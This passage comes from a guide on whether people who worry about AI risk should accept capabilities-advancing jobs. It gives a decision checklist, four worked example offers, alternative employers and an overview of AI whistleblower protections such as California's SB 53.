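2. Apply the default rule to those hours and ignore the title. If most of them would go on bringing AGI sooner, she should refuse unless she has a strong reason, which she should be able to write down in a sentence straight away. Some jobs that sound purely commercial pass this step. 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job helping a safety team work with the rest of the company is often useful, for example.

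3. Estimate how much the job would speed up AI. The formula for one person is good enough for most research jobs, and the money someone brings in is a better measure for commercial ones. The six questions about a project help when the effect depends on who uses the work. She only needs to know whether the answer is closer to minutes, days or weeks. If it could easily be weeks, hardly any personal benefit will justify the job.

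4. Name one specific benefit and say how likely it is. "I'll help with safety later" is too vague to check. "I'll move to the safety team within a year" is better, because she can ask how many people requested that move last year and how many got it. If three out of ten did, she should start from 30 percent. Career stage enters at this step, since it affects how much a person still has to learn and whether she will have time to break even on the harm. It doesn't belong in the second step, because a beginner with a frontier company's chips can still make training cheaper. If a senior person would speed up AI more, the third step should already include that.

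5. Compare the job with the best alternative, and count only the difference. If a non-profit that does no capabilities work would teach her 80 percent as much, the company's advantage is the other 20 percent, but its harm still counts in full. She should actually apply for the alternative, because it is easy to dismiss a job that nobody has offered her.

6. Show these answers to someone who gains nothing either way, without revealing which answer she prefers. That excludes the company's staff and shareholders, but also anyone who wants to hire her for something else. 80,000 Hours offers free individual advice, though its connection to Anthropic makes it a less suitable judge of an offer from there.

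7. Before accepting, write down what would make her leave. "If the company stops caring about safety" is no use, because she could always argue that it still cares a little. "If I spend less than half my time on safety for three months" is something she can check. The person from the sixth step should keep a copy.

If she is still unsure at the deadline, she should do what the default rule says.

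### Four offers

The four people in these cases are imaginary, and all of them want to reduce the risk from AI. The numbers are either invented or based on the earlier estimates, which are rough.

| Offer | Blanket norm against capabilities work | Default rule | Case-by-case norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate project improving a small model | Refuse, on a literal reading | Accept | Accept |
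| Doctoral internship on training efficiency at a frontier company | Refuse | Refuse without a strong reason | Refuse if another place would teach nearly as much |
| Sales-facing job for an experienced engineer at a frontier company | Refuse | Refuse without a strong reason | Refuse unless the extra pay would do a lot of good |
| Alignment result that also makes training cheaper | Stop, or continue only in private | Continue, but hold back the cheaper training | Discuss it with others, then probably the same |

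The undergraduate has one borrowed chip and a semester to make a small language model more accurate. She would spend about eight hours a week reading papers, fixing code and running experiments. She would learn a great deal, and her effect on AGI would almost certainly be too small to estimate, so she should do the project. A blanket norm that forbids this is too broad. A norm like Elmore's wouldn't apply to her, because it covers only jobs at frontier companies.

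The verdict would reverse if her method worked better on larger models. Suppose it saves 2 percent of the computing power on her first model, 5 percent on one ten times larger, and 9 percent on one a hundred times larger. She may have done AGI-bottleneck work by accident. She should stop, keep the result offline, and talk to a safety researcher she trusts before presenting it to her class.

The doctoral student would spend 12 weeks helping to make large training runs cheaper. By the formula, an average researcher brings AGI only about six minutes closer in that time, but headcount is a poor measure for this kind of work. Suppose she joins a team of six that has a one in ten chance of letting the company train 1 percent more on the same budget. That gain would bring AGI about five days closer if every company had it. If only this company has it, and the effect is a third as large, her one-sixth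 share of the expected speed-up is about 40 minutes.

A good enough benefit could outweigh 40 minutes. But she could learn much of the same engineering through a fellowship or at her university, and "it would look good on my CV" isn't a strong reason. She should refuse, as Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey would advise, but she should first ask whether the company's safety team takes interns. She should accept if a safety group had promised her a job on condition that she first learned to manage very large training runs, and she couldn't learn that elsewhere. The benefit would then be specific and likely, though a blanket norm would still require her to refuse.

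The engineer would spend 15 hours a week with customers, 15 building demonstrations for them, and 10 connecting the company's models to their software. Suppose he brings in $20 million a year that no AI company would otherwise have received, and the company spends all of it on AI development. By the earlier estimate for 2023, an extra $1 billion brought AGI half a day to two days closer, so his $20 million would bring it 14 to 58 minutes closer. The real figure is probably lower, because the industry has grown and some of his customers would have bought from a competitor.

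Even so, almost nothing about the job would offset the harm. He would learn little that he could use in safety work and have no say in how the company trains its models. He should refuse and ask about security jobs instead. 80,000 Hours says that safety and security roles at these companies can be very hard to fill, partly because some need many years of experience, which he has.

The most plausible reason to reverse this verdict is that he could donate the extra pay. Suppose he has given away a large part of his salary for years, and this job pays $150,000 a year more than his best alternative, enough to employ one more safety researcher. If the safety field has 600 people, a tenth of the 6,000 in the earlier estimate, and responds to extra labour in the same way, one more researcher produces over four hours of extra safety progress a year. That outweighs the hour he might take away, unless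 losing an hour does over four times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good. His record of giving matters because almost any applicant can promise to donate. Someone who shares Kutz's view of complicity would still refuse the job.

The senior alignment researcher, who works at a non-profit, has a method for finding the training examples that teach a model to deceive people. It also finds examples that teach the model nothing, and leaving those out would cut the cost of training by 10 percent. If every company did this, each could do about 11 percent more training on the same budget. On the earlier assumption that the amount of training companies can do doubles every year, AGI would come about eight weeks sooner, provided nobody else would have found the method.

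She could therefore speed up AI far more than the other three, but she also has the best reason to continue, because detecting deception could be extremely valuable. She should finish the research, publish what she learns about deception, and show the cost saving only to a few trusted people. This is harder if readers could work out the cost saving from what she publishes. She could share the method privately with safety teams, but many of them work for the companies that would most want to use it to save money. Before publishing everything, she should ask several people who disagree with each other whether it's a good idea.

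The answer would be the opposite if she worked at a frontier company, because the company would own the result and could use it in its next model. She shouldn't start without a written agreement about how the company may use the saving, and few companies are likely to sign one. But if someone else has already published the same saving, she has no reason to hold hers back.

### Where else could these people work?

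80,000 Hours lists alternatives outside the frontier companies. The list dates mostly from 2024, though someone has since updated it with government bodies' newer names.

For government work, it recommends the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which hire for both research and policy. Both pay less than AI companies, so recruiting is harder for them. People interested in policy could also try think tanks such as RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

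Among non-profits, the list includes METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI. In the second half of 2026, METR's staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In November, METR and Apollo Research signed agreements to assess OpenAI's work. LawZero, which isn't on the list, said in October that it needed staff.

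The list doesn't show which organisations are hiring, so an applicant should check each one's jobs page before treating it as her best alternative. Research places are particularly scarce. Fellowships such as GovAI's can attract thousands of applicants for fewer than 30 places. A technical person may find it easier to get a job managing researchers or running training programmes, because fewer researchers apply, although people without a technical background can compete for those jobs too.

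The doctoral student could also join a university group. 80,000 Hours mentions MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Berkeley. The engineer could build medical or other useful software at a company that applies AI without advancing it. He would face much less competition than for a safety fellowship and could learn machine learning there before applying for a safety job.

### Safeguards for someone who accepts

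Someone who joins a frontier company should keep friends outside it. 80,000 Hours warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group if they can. Expert 4 in its survey also wants people to keep reading new work on AI risk. These habits help a person notice when her views have changed for reasons she wouldn't once have accepted. Her friends are less help with this if they have all joined AI companies too, and friends outside can't judge facts she has to keep confidential.

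Expert 10 advises people to keep asking whether they could move to a job more exclusively focused on doing good, and whether their recent decisions have made that harder. Savings make it easier to quit. Someone who spends $5,000 a month could live for six months without a salary on $30,000. Because savings run out, avoiding a mortgage that only an AI company's salary could pay is at least as important. Neither precaution is enough for a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job.

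She should also plan as if shares she hasn't yet earned were worth nothing, and sell or donate the others when the company's rules allow. She will then lose less money if she criticises the company or leaves, though she may still care too much about her status there.

A review date matters because someone whose views drift slowly may never reach a day when leaving seems necessary. After six months, she can compare her calendar with the list of hours from the first step. If she expected 30 hours a week of safety work and is doing 12, her role has changed even if her title hasn't. 80,000 Hours tells people to act when this happens, by leaving if necessary. Her views may already have drifted by the time of the review, so she should use the conditions she wrote down before joining and let the outsider who kept a copy ask the questions. A reorganisation or a new manager is a good reason to hold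 the review early.

Expert 10 advises employees to spend at least 95 percent of their working time on the job, which leaves up to two hours of a 40-hour week for questioning the company's conduct. An employee could use that time to read the results of a worrying test and then ask why the release went ahead. The expert thinks someone who is performing badly should concentrate entirely on the job or leave. 80,000 Hours adds that people should be selective about which objections they raise, since some could hurt their chances of promotion.

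The split makes sense only if the job itself is worth doing, and it is meant for ordinary weeks. An employee who finds that her company is hiding a dangerous incident should spend as much time as she needs dealing with it.

### What protects people who speak out?

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after media coverage, not because a law required it to. That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because the dangers the staff feared weren't illegal.

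By 2026 OpenAI's staff could criticise the company more freely, but they couldn't be sure where the limits were. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he could say so. About three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had fired him, Wang and Balesni.

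Their accounts suggest that contact with outsiders can be riskier than public criticism. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers write in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. In Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers and wrote the article with Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google DeepMind, so it isn't neutral. In the statement quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI says its investigation found a breach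 of trust beyond what the letter describes. Whoever is right, an employee who works with outside evaluators should get written approval for what she shares, even if sharing it is her job.

California has the most detailed law on these disclosures. Its frontier AI act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text published by FindLaw bars developers from punishing covered employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so it may not protect the kind of conversation that Korbak says he lost his job over.

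The act also protects some employees more than others. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of the act, but only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The engineer in the sales-facing job probably wouldn't qualify, but a safety researcher might, though the definition is unclear. The act also applies only to employment contracts under California law.

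The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets the threshold at a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the act, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

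The law does give staff some practical help. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025), employers must tell staff about their rights every year and give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. They must also send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly summaries to directors. A new employee should find out how the reporting channel works before she needs it.

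Most other states protect only people who report broken laws, though New York is an exception, according to Sayidali and colleagues. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers and will gain new powers over large developers on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Connecticut has also adopted protections, according to Tam's overview of the new rules, *United States*.

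In early November 2026, there was still no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors, including when they report a substantial and specific danger to the public even though nobody has broken a law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it isn't yet clear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

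Even a good law may not help an employee who can't prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Someone with an offer should therefore ask to see the company's confidentiality, arbitration and leaving agreements before she accepts, and pay her own employment lawyer to read them. She can negotiate those terms or turn down the job much more easily before she has shares to lose.
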